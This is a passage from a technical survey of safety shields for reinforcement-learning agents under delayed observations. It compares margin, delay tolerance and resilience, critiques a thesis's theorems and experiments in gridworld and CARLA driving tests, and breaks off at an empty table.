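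The definition requires only that at least one list leaves a safe action. One round into lane A, the car's state therefore counts as tolerating any delay, because the list might contain "left" for the moment when the car reaches the obstacle. If the list contains "right" for that moment instead, the car will crash. Cano Córdoba points out that an agent that has followed ξ_δ from the start never reaches a state with a list that leaves it no safe action.

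### Raising the delay one round at a time

One way to solve a game under delay is to build a larger game without delay, in which each state consists of the last state seen and the list of actions sent since. This gives |𝒜|^δ copies of every state. *What’s to Come is Still Unsure* calls this impractical for non-trivial delays and proposes an incremental algorithm instead, which Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*, develop further. The algorithm works as follows:

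1. Solve the game without delay to get ξ₀, and discard the lost states.
2. For delay d, take each remaining state s and each list of actions y₁, …, y_d, with the oldest first. Find every agent state s″ that the play could reach when the agent plays y₁ from s. From s″ the agent has d − 1 actions outstanding, and the previous stage has already solved that problem. Keep the actions that are safe from every s″:

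$$\xi_d(s,[y_1,\dots,y_d]) = \bigcap_{s''} \xi_{d-1}(s'',[y_2,\dots,y_d])$$

3. Remove actions that lead to a dead end. If the agent sends the action a, it will next see one of the states s″, with the list y₂, …, y_d, a. If any of these combinations has no safe action, remove a. Repeat until nothing changes.
4. Discard every state that has no safe action for any list, and go on to delay d + 1.

A state that fails at one delay fails at all longer ones, so discarded states never need to be rechecked. A state discarded at delay d has a delay tolerance of d − 1.

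We run the algorithm on the lanes with m = 2. Let F be the fork and C a state one round before it. The car is in A1 or B1 after the environment has chosen the lane, and in A2 or B2 at the obstacle. The table lists the actions the agent can safely send next.

| Last state seen | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | both | both | none |
| F | both | both | none |
| A1 | both | left | both, if the list has "left" for A2 |
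| B1 | both | right | both, if the list has "right" for B2 |
| A2 | left | both, if the list has "left" for A2 | both, if the list has "left" for A2 |
| B2 | right | both, if the list has "right" for B2 | both, if the list has "right" for B2 |

At delay 2, an agent that last saw F is already at the obstacle. Step 2 combines the delay-1 entries for A1 and B1, which are "left" and "right". These entries have no action in common, so the algorithm discards F.

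State C passes step 2 because both actions were safe from F at delay 1. But whatever the agent sends, it will see F next and have no safe action, so step 3 removes both actions from C as well. The extra round before the fork gives C a margin of 4, compared with 3 for F, but both states have a delay tolerance of 1.

Chen, Fränzle and Li's *Synthesizing Controllers for Safety Games under Delayed Information* provides DGame, a tool that uses this method. It takes a game and a delay, and returns either a winning strategy or the smallest delay at which none exists. The starting state's delay tolerance is that smallest delay minus 1. The algorithm would run forever on states that tolerate every delay, so Cano Córdoba stops it at a chosen maximum. A state whose value equals the maximum tolerates at least that much delay.

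### Ten quiet rounds and two doors

Longer lanes increase both the margin and the delay tolerance, which makes the margin look like a good guide to delay tolerance. The next game has a long margin but no delay tolerance.

An agent walks down a corridor for ten rounds, and nothing it does there matters. It then enters a room with two doors. At the end of each round, starting with the round the agent arrives, the environment marks one door as fatal. The agent must go through one of the doors, and the unmarked one leads back into the same room.

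An agent that sees the current mark can survive forever. At the start of the corridor, its margin is 11, because losing takes ten rounds of walking and one wrong door. With a delay of one round, the agent sees the previous mark but not the current one. Either door could then be fatal, so the delay tolerance is 0. A corridor of 1,000 rounds would raise the margin to 1,001 but leave the delay tolerance at 0.

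A car at a fork with m = 5 has a margin of 6 and tolerates a delay of four rounds, but a shield that ranked states by margin would rank the start of the corridor higher.

Cano Córdoba warns of such cases, in which a state is far from any unsafe state but the environment can force the agent towards one. In the corridor, every action lowers the margin by 1, but delay tolerance never has to fall. If the agent can guarantee safety from a state under a delay of δ rounds, step 3 of the algorithm ensures that it has an action after which every possible next state also tolerates δ.

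The margin does protect against a single blackout, in which the agent sees nothing for a while and then sees the current state again. From a state with margin k, the agent can take any k − 1 actions during the blackout and still be in W at the end. In the corridor, it could go ten rounds without seeing the state, as long as it sees the current mark when it enters the room. But under a constant delay, the agent never sees the current state.

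### One wrong move from failure

On the ledge without wind, the environment has only one move in every state. Position 3 has a margin of 1, but an agent there can tolerate any delay because the last state it saw and the actions it has sent since determine where it is. With a delay of 100 rounds, it can step up to 4 and stand still from then on, and it will be safe before any observation arrives.

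Position 3 on the windy ledge also tolerates any delay, but for a different reason. Although the agent can't know its position, since it doesn't know when the wind has blown, stepping up is safe from every winning position. All six winning positions therefore have infinite delay tolerance, while their margins range from 1 to 3.

Both ledges have a **blind plan**, a fixed infinite sequence of actions that keeps the agent safe whatever the environment does. A state has infinite delay tolerance exactly when such a plan exists. An agent following a blind plan needs no observations, so it stays safe under any delay. Conversely, an agent with delay δ has to choose its first δ actions without seeing their results, so if it can guarantee safety under every delay, there are safe blind plans of every finite length. Because the agent has finitely many actions to choose from, at least one first action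 begins arbitrarily long safe plans. Repeating this argument for each later action gives an infinite safe plan.

The lanes have no blind plan, because any action the agent chooses in advance for the obstacle is wrong in one of them. The room with two doors has no blind plan either.

We can join these pieces to build a state with any margin M ≥ 1 and any delay tolerance T ≥ 0. The game starts with M − 1 rounds in which no action affects the outcome. The agent then reaches a trap in a known place, where one action is fatal and the other leads to a fork with lanes of T + 1 rounds. The trap makes the margin M, but the agent can avoid it at any delay by counting the rounds. The lanes limit the delay tolerance to T. With full memory, neither number limits the other as long as the margin is finite. An infinite margin implies infinite delay tolerance, because no path leads to a lost state.

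### The theorems for full memory

Cano Córdoba proves two theorems showing that, for agents that remember all δ of their outstanding actions, neither measure gives a general guarantee about the other. In the thesis's experiments, however, the two values were equal most of the time.

According to Theorem 4.2, for every delay δ > 0 and every k ≥ 0 there is a game with a state whose delay tolerance is less than δ and whose margin is at least δ + k + 1. The proof is by induction on k. The base case is a version of the lanes in which one of the two actions also switches lanes. Switching doesn't help the agent, because it knows how often it has switched but not which lane it started in. Each induction step adds states that lengthen the shortest paths out of W by one round, while the delay tolerance stays below δ.

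As written, the induction step has a gap. It assumes that every shortest path out of W passes through a state from which the agent, δ rounds later, will reach the edge of W and have to guess. This can fail in a game that satisfies the induction hypothesis. Suppose the environment can send the agent either towards the fork or down a side track where the agent always knows where it is. The side track may be one of the shortest ways out of W, even though the agent can leave that way only through its own mistake.

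The theorem is still true, and the corridor example proves it without induction. If the room with two doors comes after δ + k rounds in which no move matters, the starting state has a delay tolerance of 0 and a margin of δ + k + 1.

Theorem 4.3 covers the opposite case. For every δ > 0 and k > 0, there is a game with a state whose margin is at most δ and whose delay tolerance is at least δ + k. The thesis proves it using games where the environment has only one move in each state, and this proof is sound. Position 3 on the windless ledge is such a state for every δ and k, because its margin is 1 and its delay tolerance is infinite.

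### The theorem for limited memory

Theorem 4.1 does relate the margin to delay, but for an agent that remembers only its last μ actions. If a state is controllable under delay δ with memory μ, then

$$\varphi_r(s) \geq \delta - \mu + 1$$

For example, with a delay of five rounds and a memory of two actions, a controllable state must have a margin of at least 4.

In the proof, the agent last saw s, has sent δ actions since then, and has forgotten the first δ − μ of them. If the margin of s is at most δ − μ, some sequence of δ − μ actions, together with suitable environment moves, takes the play out of W. The forgotten actions might have been that sequence. Once the play is outside W, the environment can keep it there whatever the remembered actions were, so the agent has no action that is certain to be safe.

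The bound limits the tolerable delay at a state to its margin plus μ − 1. A short margin can therefore rule out a long delay for an agent with little memory, but a long margin never guarantees that a delay is tolerable. For an agent without memory at the start of the ten-round corridor, the theorem rules out only delays of more than ten rounds, although even a one-round delay is too long. With full memory, μ equals δ, so the theorem implies only that the margin is at least 1, which is true of every state in W.

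The proof also depends on what "controllable" means. When memory is shorter than the delay, the thesis's algorithm treats a forgotten action as if it could have been any action. But an agent that follows a fixed strategy could only have sent actions that the strategy permits. The thesis's own definition of a strategy under delay reflects this, since it is restricted to plays in which every action comes from the strategy.

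On the windy ledge, the strategy "always step up" needs no memory and is safe from position 3 under any delay. With δ = 5 and μ = 0, the theorem would require a margin of at least 6, but the margin at position 3 is 1. So the theorem is false if "controllable" means that some strategy with that much memory is safe, though it is correct for the states that the algorithm classifies as controllable. When memory is limited, the algorithm can miss a safe strategy.

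This also affects a formula that Cano Córdoba derives from the theorem for the minimum memory a winning strategy needs:

$$\mu \geq \delta - \varphi_r(s_0) + 1$$

From position 3 with a delay of five rounds, the formula gives a memory of five actions, although a strategy of always stepping up requires none. This is the memory the algorithm needs, which may be more than a particular strategy needs.

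An agent can sometimes work out an action that it has not stored. *Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Winter and Zimmermann, 2023) gives an example with a delay of one round in which the agent must at one point repeat its last action, as in Cano Córdoba's two-action game. The agent can work out that action from the state it saw one round earlier, because its strategy determined the action from that state.

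### What the two measures cost to compute

The margin search takes linear time, but the cost of the delay analysis grows exponentially with the number of actions the agent remembers. The bound in the thesis is

$$O(\delta \cdot |S_{ag}| \cdot |\mathcal{A}_{env}| \cdot |\mathcal{A}|^{\mu})$$

where S_ag is the set of agent states and 𝒜_env the set of environment actions. For full memory, the exponent is δ.

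In the driving model with two cars, each car can be at 51 distances from the crossing and have 21 speeds, which makes about 1.15 million combinations. With three actions per car, the margin search examines about 7 million moves. The expression in the thesis's bound comes to about 280 million steps for a delay of three rounds and about 2 trillion for ten. The 2023 paper by Cano Córdoba and colleagues gave a much looser worst-case bound of O(|S|^δ), which would be more than 10¹⁸ for three rounds.

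These figures don't include the savings from discarding states between stages. *What's to Come is Still Unsure* reports that even a simple implementation of the incremental algorithm was faster than the best general-purpose solvers once the delay was non-trivial.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the exponential growth altogether. Fränzle and colleagues prove that deciding whether the agent can win a safety game under every delay is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve this problem using memory polynomial in the size of the game, but the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved in polynomial memory. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

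The difficulty is easier to see with blind plans, in which the agent acts without seeing anything. To check a blind plan, a program has to track the set of states the play could be in after each action. A game with n agent states has up to 2^n such sets. If a blind plan keeps the agent safe for more than 2^n rounds, some set must occur twice, and the agent can stay safe forever by repeating the actions between those two occurrences.

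A state that tolerates a delay of 2^n rounds therefore tolerates every delay. Chen and co-authors had conjectured that such an exponential threshold exists, and Fränzle and colleagues proved it by translating the problem into an older type of game, in which one player must announce its moves several rounds in advance, and applying the known results. They also proved that the threshold sometimes has to be exponential, because in some small games the agent tolerates exponentially long delays but not all delays. Passing the test at a practical maximum, such as three or ten rounds, is therefore no evidence that a state tolerates every delay.

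Deciding whether the agent can win under one given delay is also hard. Fränzle and colleagues prove that this is PSPACE-hard if the input gives the delay in binary. Building the delay into the game graph solves the problem in doubly exponential time, since the delay can be exponential in its number of digits and the number of lists is exponential in the delay. They leave open whether a faster method exists.

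### Delay in continuous time

In all these games, the agent sends one action per round, so the list of outstanding actions stays the same length once play is under way. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* extends the theory to timed games, where time is continuous, the agent may schedule actions whenever the rules allow, and each action takes effect after a fixed delay.

In the paper's example, a box on a conveyor belt passes through four positions, spending 8 to 10 seconds in each. A piston must kick the box while it is in the fourth position, and the agent can schedule a kick either 13 or 22 seconds ahead. When the box arrives at the second position, it will reach the fourth after 16 to 20 seconds and stay there for 8 to 10 seconds. It is therefore certain to be there between 20 and 24 seconds later, so the agent can schedule a kick with the 22-second delay.

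If the box may instead spend between 6 and 10 seconds in each position, it could arrive at the fourth as late as 20 seconds from now or leave it as early as 18, so no moment is certain to be right. According to the paper, no strategy works in this case, even if the agent waits for later observations and uses the 13-second delay. As in the lanes, the possible states have spread too far apart for any single action to suit them all.

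Whether an algorithm can solve timed games depends on how many scheduled actions can be outstanding at once. If there is no limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the agent has a winning strategy, even when the environment has no moves of its own. The queue can then store an unlimited amount of information, so a game can simulate any computer program. Solving the game would mean deciding whether that program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program.

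If the queue has a fixed limit, a program can convert the game into an ordinary delay-free timed game by adding one clock for each action that may be outstanding. Existing tools such as UPPAAL can then solve it. The procedure takes doubly exponential time, and the problem is known to require at least exponential time.

Sometimes the rules of the game already limit the number of outstanding actions. On the conveyor belt, the agent must wait at least 8 seconds between scheduling kicks, and each kick is delayed by at most 22 seconds. With these values, the paper's general formula gives a limit of four.

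## Using the margin to choose corrective actions: the rule and the experiments

Under a delay, a post-shield has to replace a blocked action without knowing the current state. Cano Córdoba and colleagues first solve the game for the given delay, so every candidate action is safe, and then rank the candidates by the average margin they lead to.

### The averaging rule

Suppose the agent last saw state s and has since sent the δ actions in the list ȳ. For each allowed action a, the shield follows every path the play could take from s through the listed actions and then a. It averages the margins of the states where these paths end, and plays the action with the highest average:

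$$\chi(s,\bar y) = \arg\max_{a \in \xi_\delta(s,\bar y)} \frac{1}{|F_{\delta+1}(s,\bar y a)|}\sum_{s' \in F_{\delta+1}(s,\bar y a)} \varphi_r(s')$$

Here ȳa is the list with a added at the end, and F_{δ+1} contains each state once for every path that leads to it. The definition in the thesis uses F_δ, but its worked example uses states δ + 1 rounds ahead, which is necessary for a to affect the result. The delay-tolerance rule is the same formula with φ_c in place of φ_r.

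In the windy ledge example with a delay of one round, the agent last observed position 5, has sent "stand still", and now proposes to step down. It is at 4 or 5, depending on the wind. Stepping down from 4 could end at 2, which is lost, so the shield must replace the action with standing still or stepping up.

| Wind blows in | End if it stands still | Margin | End if it steps up | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
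| neither round | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| first round only | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| second round only | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| both rounds | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.25 | | 1.75 |

The shield steps up.

The 2023 paper averages margins over distinct states instead of paths. On the ledge, this changes the averages to 1.33 and 1.67 but not the choice of action. In other games, the choice can change. Suppose three of an action's four paths end in the same state of margin 1 and the fourth ends in a state of margin 7. The average is 2.5 over paths and 4 over states. If the alternative action always leads to margin 3, the thesis's rule selects the alternative, while the paper's rule selects the first action.

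### What an average can hide

Suppose the shield can choose between two safe actions, each with four possible paths:

| Action | Margins at the ends of the paths | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 1 |
| y | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |

The rule picks x. If the environment then takes the first path, the agent's next action may be unsafe, and the shield may have to step in again. After y, the agent could take any two actions before the shield might have to step in again. A rule that maximised the lowest margin would pick y.

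An infinite margin distorts the average even more. If even one of an action's paths leads to a state from which failure is impossible, the action's average is infinite whatever the other margins are, so any two such actions tie. A designer can avoid this by capping the margin. The problem doesn't arise in the treasure gridworld described below, because the robot can always walk into the child.

Cano Córdoba calls the average an expected value, assuming that all paths of the same length are equally likely. The shield therefore determines which actions are safe against the worst possible environment, but chooses among them as if the environment were random. Cano Córdoba suggests using real probabilities where a designer has them, but leaves this to future work.

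Treating all paths as equally likely also differs from treating all moves as equally likely. Suppose the environment first chooses between two states, one with a single move in the next round and the other with nine. Nine of the ten paths go through the second state, so the rule gives it a weight of 90%, although an environment that picked each move uniformly at random would go there half the time.

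The thesis illustrates both rules on its small grid with two forbidden fields. With a delay of one round, the agent last saw the robot beside a forbidden field and has sent the move "up". The shield now allows only "up" or "left". According to the thesis, the delay-tolerance rule picks "left", by an average of 2.85 to 2.81, and the margin rule picks "up". But the second result comes from comparing "up" with "right", which the shield forbids. Applying the formula to the two allowed moves gives an average margin of about 1.8 for "left" and 1.6 for "up", so the margin rule should also pick "left".

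### The treasure gridworld

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the two rules in a larger grid, nine fields high, with walls that form four narrow dead ends. The agent controls a robot and the environment controls a child, and a state is unsafe if both are on the same field. The child moves one field at a time. To make up for the delay, the robot has a larger set of 25 actions, which let it stay put, move one or two fields, or make an L-shaped move of three fields.

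The grid always has one treasure on it. When the robot reaches the treasure, the robot scores a point and another treasure appears at a random place. The child chases the robot, with some randomness in its moves. Each play lasted 2,000 steps, and each figure is the average of 100 plays. The thesis added the results for the pre-shield.

| | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
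| **Score** | | | | |
| Pre-shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Margin rule | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Delay-tolerance rule | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| **Interventions** | | | | |
| Pre-shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |
| Margin rule | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Delay-tolerance rule | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |

All these shields are safe by construction within the model, so the table leaves out collisions. It shows how much the shields interfere and how much treasure the robot still collects.

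Delay made every shield more restrictive. With the margin rule, interventions rose by 34% between delay 0 and delay 3, and the score fell by 37%. Delay makes the child's current position less certain, so the shield has to keep the robot further from the child's last known position.

The rule's averages also give paths on which the child walks away the same weight as paths on which it approaches, but in the experiment the child chases the robot. The average margin at the ends of the paths is therefore likely to be lower than the shield calculates.

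### How far apart the two rules are

The next table gives the margin rule's results relative to those of the delay-tolerance rule.

| | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | +6.9% | +12.1% | +6.7% | −0.6% |
| Score | +2.9% | +1.2% | −0.9% | −2.5% |

The margin rule needed more interventions than the other rule at delays 0 to 2 and about the same number at delay 3. The differences in score were small, and neither rule scored consistently higher. Cano Córdoba reports that both rules picked the same corrective action in most states, so the differences come from the remaining states.

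Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how much the number of interventions varied between plays, so it is hard to know how much of each gap is chance. If the standard deviation were 20, the gap of 5.9 at delay 0 would be about two standard errors, and the gap of 11.6 at delay 1 about four. If it were 40, only the gap at delay 1 would reach two.

The delay-tolerance rule was ahead of the margin rule at delay 0, but its lead had gone by delay 3. The 2023 paper's reasoning suggests the opposite pattern. Cano Córdoba and colleagues designed the delay-tolerance rule to reduce the interventions that delay causes, and the margin rule to reduce those that unsafe actions cause in general, so the delay-tolerance rule should do relatively better as the delay grows.

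This may be because delay tolerance was computed only up to a delay of 3, so no state has a higher value. A shield for delay 3 allows an action only if every state that could follow tolerates a delay of at least 3. All those states therefore have the value 3, so every allowed action has the same average and the rule can't distinguish between them. At delay 2 the only possible values are 2 and 3, while at delay 0 they run from 0 to 3.

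The paper states this cutoff for its timing runs on the same grid. If the plays also used it, the delay-tolerance shield at delay 3 chose actions by the program's tie-breaking method. The margin rule did only 0.6% better than that shield.

### The missing comparison

Compared with the pre-shield, the margin rule reduced interventions by 23% at delay 0 and by 33% at delay 3. It also reduced interventions per treasure from 2.3 to 2.1 at delay 0 and from 6.0 to 4.6 at delay 3. The thesis concludes that choosing corrective actions by margin or delay tolerance tends to stabilise the agent's behaviour.

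However, the comparison changes both the type of shield and the use of the margin. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pre-shield leaves the final choice among the safe actions to the agent. A robot trying to reach the treasure behind the child can keep choosing the safe action that brings it closest, and so keep running into the shield's limits. A post-shield replaces any unsafe action the robot picks, and almost any replacement might move the robot away from the child. The reduction could therefore come mostly from using a post-shield rather than from the margin.

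Separating the two effects would have required a post-shield that picks its replacements arbitrarily from the safe actions, but neither the 2023 paper nor the thesis includes one. It would have been a natural baseline, since *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) reports that existing shields commonly sample safe actions at random or switch to a fixed fallback controller.

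Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one can work well. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs of each. No shielded agent broke a safety rule. They found that random safe actions might do better than a purpose-built fallback controller, and concluded that a designer who can easily sample safe actions doesn't need such a controller.

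On the quadrotor, the safety mechanism also intervened much less with random replacement than with action masking. Masking corresponds to a pre-shield, so this difference resembles the gap in the treasure gridworld, except that the replacements here ignore the margin. The comparison between replacement and masking is loose because Krasowski and colleagues had to measure intervention differently for each. For replacement, they counted the share of steps on which the shield changed an action, and for masking, they measured the size of the set of safe actions.

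The same benchmark also supports the idea behind the margin rule. It included shields that change an unsafe action as little as possible, which tended to leave the agent at the edge of the safe set, with few safe actions on the next step. A few unsafe choices in a row quickly made this worse. The paper suggests moving the action some distance inside the safe set instead, which is similar to maximising a margin. Jin and colleagues describe a related problem in which shields that wait until the last moment to intervene can make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe region.

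The margin rule also doesn't account for the agent's task. The robot scored 15% lower with it than with the pre-shield at delay 0, and 11% lower at delay 3. Other rules are meant to preserve the agent's intentions. Könighofer and colleagues suggest replacing an unsafe action with a similar one, while Jin and colleagues choose the replacement by predicted reward. Their shield checks whether the agent's plan stays safe for a set number of steps. If it doesn't, the shield simulates the agent with unsafe actions already corrected, updates a local copy of the agent's estimates of future reward, and uses the updated estimates to choose an action. In their gridworld experiments, looking only a few steps ahead was often enough to find the best path.

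### Driving tests in CARLA

Cano Córdoba and colleagues also ran shields in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic physics. They made its standard autonomous driver more reckless so that the shield would have something to correct. Because the safety game is much simpler than the simulator, they added a safety allowance by overestimating how fast cars accelerate and underestimating how hard they brake.

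The first scenario uses the driving model with two cars at a crossing and half-second time steps, but the shield receives information about the other car late. The game represents distances in 2-metre steps up to 100 metres and speeds in 1 m/s steps up to 20 m/s. In the game, cars accelerate or brake at 2 m/s².

The paper describes the unsafe states as collisions, but its formula covers every state in which the two cars are equally far from the crossing. Two cars on different roads, each 60 metres away, would count as a collision. The formula includes the real collisions at the crossing, but it could make the shield act much earlier than necessary.

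With no delay, the shield braked continuously until the car was out of danger. With longer delays, it braked earlier and intervened for longer, often switching on and off several times during one approach. It braked for the worst move the other car could make, and released the brake when later observations showed that the car had not made it. The shield prevented a collision in every test, across varied starting positions and speeds, but the number of tests is not reported.

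In the second scenario, a car approaches a crossing with pedestrians, who can move 1 metre in any direction in each step. During a delay of three steps, or 1.5 seconds, a pedestrian can move 3 metres from their last observed position, and a car at 10 m/s travels 15 metres. The shield therefore started braking further from the observed pedestrian as the delay grew. Rounding errors occasionally led to states with no allowed action, but the car never broke the safety rule.

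These tests show that a shield computed from a coarse game can work in a much more detailed simulator. They don't show whether the margin helped, because they included no other replacement rule for comparison.

It isn't clear which rule the car in the first scenario followed. The 2023 paper describes shields that maximise the expected margin. The thesis repeats this but also says that the shield always took the most cautious safe action, ranking braking as the most cautious, then coasting, then accelerating.

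The two rules can select different actions. Suppose the shielded car is closer to the crossing than the other car, and braking would let the other car draw level. If coasting and accelerating are both safe, the cautious rule selects coasting. Accelerating would widen the gap, which increases the margin or leaves it unchanged, so the margin rule would tend to select accelerating.

With pedestrians the conflict should be rarer, because a state in the game is unsafe only if the car is moving faster than 2 m/s. Braking is usually both the most cautious action and the one that leads away from the unsafe states. A shield that simply braked whenever it intervened might have produced much the same results.

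### How long the shields took to compute

The authors computed each driving shield in advance, on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory.

| Delay | Two cars | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 1 step (0.5 s) | 13 s | 9 s |
| 2 steps (1 s) | 48 s | 34 s |
| 3 steps (1.5 s) | 167 s | 119 s |

While the car drives, the shield only looks up its answer in a table, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible.

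After the first step, each step of delay multiplied the computation time by about 3.5 in both scenarios. If that continued, the two-car shield would take about two hours to compute for a 3-second delay and 12 days for a 5-second delay. Most of these times would still be acceptable for a shield computed only once, but the table also grows, because it needs an entry for every list of outstanding actions.

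The averaging takes longer than finding the margins. Cano Córdoba's bound on its running time grows with (agent actions × environment actions)^δ, where δ is the delay in steps. With three actions for each car, this factor is 9 for a one-step delay and 729 for a three-step delay.

The 2023 paper recommends the margin rule because it achieved almost the same interference rates as the delay-tolerance rule with less computation. How much less depends on the shield's delay. Computing delay tolerance up to 3 requires solving the game for every delay up to 3, even if the shield is for a delay of 0, while the margin rule requires only the solution for the shield's own delay. In the two-car model, that is roughly the difference between the 167 seconds and the 1.5 seconds in the table. At a delay of 3, both rules require the same solution, so most of the time saving disappears.

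## Counting wrong moves instead of all moves

The margin counts harmless moves as well as mistakes, so a state with a margin of ten may be a single mistake away from failure. Resilience is instead the smallest number of overridden moves that can make an agent fail when it otherwise plays as well as possible.

### Overridden moves

Dallal, Neider and Tabuada (2016) introduced the idea for safety games in *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances*. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017) extended it to other kinds of task in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*. Both papers add disturbances to an ordinary game, which are events that override the agent's move and send the play to another position. For example, an actuator may jam or a robot arm may fail to grip an object.

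The model treats overrides as rare events but doesn't assume a particular frequency. If the environment could cause them at will, it could often force a failure, and the designer would then find no winning strategy. The designer could instead model realistically when overrides occur, but such a model is hard to build and makes the game much larger.

A strategy is k-resilient from a state s if it wins every play from s with fewer than k overrides. The resilience of s is the highest value the agent can achieve:

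$$r(s) = \sup\{k : \text{the agent has a } k\text{-resilient strategy from } s\}$$

From a state with resilience 3, the agent can survive any two overrides but not every set of three. Lost states have resilience 0, and winning states have at least 1 because the agent wins from them if no overrides occur.

Neider and colleagues illustrate the possible values with a girl, Alice, whose father repeatedly asks her to fetch water in a clay jug. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong. If she sends her older brother, her father may get angry, which she can tolerate any finite number of times but not forever. If she sends her younger brother, he may break the jug, and she fails if that happens even once. The older brother's case can't arise in a safety game on a finite graph, because a failure happens at a particular moment, after only finitely many overrides. A strategy that survives every finite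 number of overrides therefore survives infinitely many.

### One mistake in ten moves

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor for nine rounds in which none of its choices matter. In the tenth round it must go through one of two doors. One door is always fatal, and the other leads to a room where the agent is safe forever. The margin at the start is 10, but the resilience is 1, because a single override at the doors is enough to send the agent through the fatal one.

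Now suppose the agent stands on a long open line, three steps from an edge. In each round it can step towards the edge, stand still or step away, and there is no wind. An override can replace its move with either of the other two. Three overrides in a row take the agent over the edge, but two can't, because the agent never steps towards the edge by choice and can undo a wrong step as soon as it regains control.

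| Starting state | Margin | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, ten moves from failure | 10 | 1 |
| Open line, three steps from the edge | 3 | 3 |

A designer who compared margins to find the state that tolerates more errors would pick the wrong one. The margin of 10 is still correct for a working shield, which never has to intervene before the tenth move. But if the shield or an actuator may fail once, the agent is better off on the line.

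Resilience can never exceed the margin if every agent move may also occur as an override. If a shortest path from s to a lost state contains m agent moves, an opponent can keep the play on this path, whatever strategy the agent follows, by overriding each move that departs from it. That takes at most m overrides, and from the lost state the environment can force a failure without any more. The opponent may need far fewer, because it needs no override when the agent's own move stays on the path, which happens nine times in the corridor.

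### The two updates

The algorithm for computing resilience works backwards from the lost states and alternates between two updates. One allows one more override. The other adds everything that the environment can then force for free. For safety games, Neider and colleagues describe it in their later paper on infinite graphs:

1. Give every lost state the value 0, and set k = 0.
2. Find every agent state without a value from which one override can lead to a state with value k. Give these states the value k + 1.
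3. Give k + 1 to every state without a value from which the environment can force the play into a state with a value, working backwards as in the search for lost states.
4. Increase k by 1 and return to step 2. Stop when step 2 finds nothing new, and give the remaining states the value infinity.

In the corridor, step 2 gives the state in front of the doors the value 1, because an override can send the agent through the fatal door. Every move in the previous round leads to that state, so step 3 gives the previous state the value 1 too. Repeating step 3 gives every earlier state the value 1, back to the start of the corridor. A margin search would instead add 1 for each of these rounds.

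On the open line, step 2 gives the value 1 to the position next to the edge. Step 3 adds no other position, because the agent can always step away. The next position gets the value 2, and the one after it gets 3.

If any agent move can occur as an override, a program can compute these values in linear time. It keeps the counters from the forced-distance search and gives an agent state the current value when the state's last remaining move is used up. If only some of the state's moves are used up, it goes on a waiting list and gets the next value, unless its counter reaches zero first.

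The result satisfies a formula that combines those for the margin and forced distance. For a winning state s,

$$r(s) = \min\Big\{1 + \min_{\sigma}\min_{s'} r(s'),\ \max_{\sigma}\min_{s'} r(s')\Big\}$$

The expression before the comma covers a round with an override, which counts as 1 and lets the opponent pick the action. The expression after the comma covers a round in which the agent picks, which counts as 0. Because the agent's rounds add nothing, a wrong table can also satisfy the formula, such as one that gives every safe position on the open line the value 1. Resilience is the largest solution, so a program can't verify a table of resilience values just by checking that it satisfies the formula, although that kind of check does work for margins.

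The values also give the agent a strategy. At a state with resilience k, the agent can choose an action that keeps the resilience at least k, whatever the environment does. An override lowers the resilience by at most 1. The agent therefore doesn't need to remember anything, not even how many overrides have happened.

Other tasks require a more powerful version of step 3. A delivery robot may need to pass a dangerous spot because it would fail its task if it stayed away forever. Neider and colleagues call their version the risk update because it also finds the states where the agent has to take such a risk. Each update solves games that combine the original task with avoiding the states already given a value. The total number of games is at most proportional to the number of states, so computing resilience takes only a polynomial factor more time than finding an ordinary winning strategy.

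### When the two measures agree

In the windy ledge example used to define the margin, resilience and margin are equal at every position. Step 2 first gives the value 1 to positions 3 and 4 with the agent to move. Step 3 adds positions 4 and 5 with the wind to move, but not position 5 with the agent to move, because the agent can step up to 6. Later passes give 2 to positions 5 and 6, and 3 to positions 7 and 8.

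The agent can offset the wind's push by stepping up. If it steps up from 5, for example, the wind can only push it back to 5. At the top, the agent can't step any higher, so the wind can push it from 8 to 7, but both positions have a margin of 3. Every round that brings the agent closer to a lost state therefore needs an override.

This gives a general test. Margin and resilience agree at every winning state exactly when the agent always has an action that doesn't lower the margin, whatever the environment does next. If the agent always has such an action, only overrides can lower the margin, by at most 1 each, so an opponent needs as many overrides as the margin. Conversely, the agent always has an action that preserves its resilience, so if the two measures are equal everywhere, that action also preserves the margin. Once a program has computed the margins, it can run this test by checking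 each move once. The corridor fails the test because every action there lowers the margin.

Forced distance can also be expressed as a resilience. Neider and colleagues change the game so that a move chosen by either player takes effect only when an override carries it out. Each move then uses one override, so the resilience of a state equals the number of moves within which the environment can force a failure in the original game.

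### Deciding which overrides are possible

The equality on the windy ledge depends on an override being able to produce any of the agent's three moves. A designer may know more about which faults are possible. If the only possible fault is a motor that fails to start, an override can make the agent stand still but can't make it step down. On a slippery ledge, an override might send the agent two positions down, farther than it could step itself. The wind may still blow after each override.

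| Possible overrides | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
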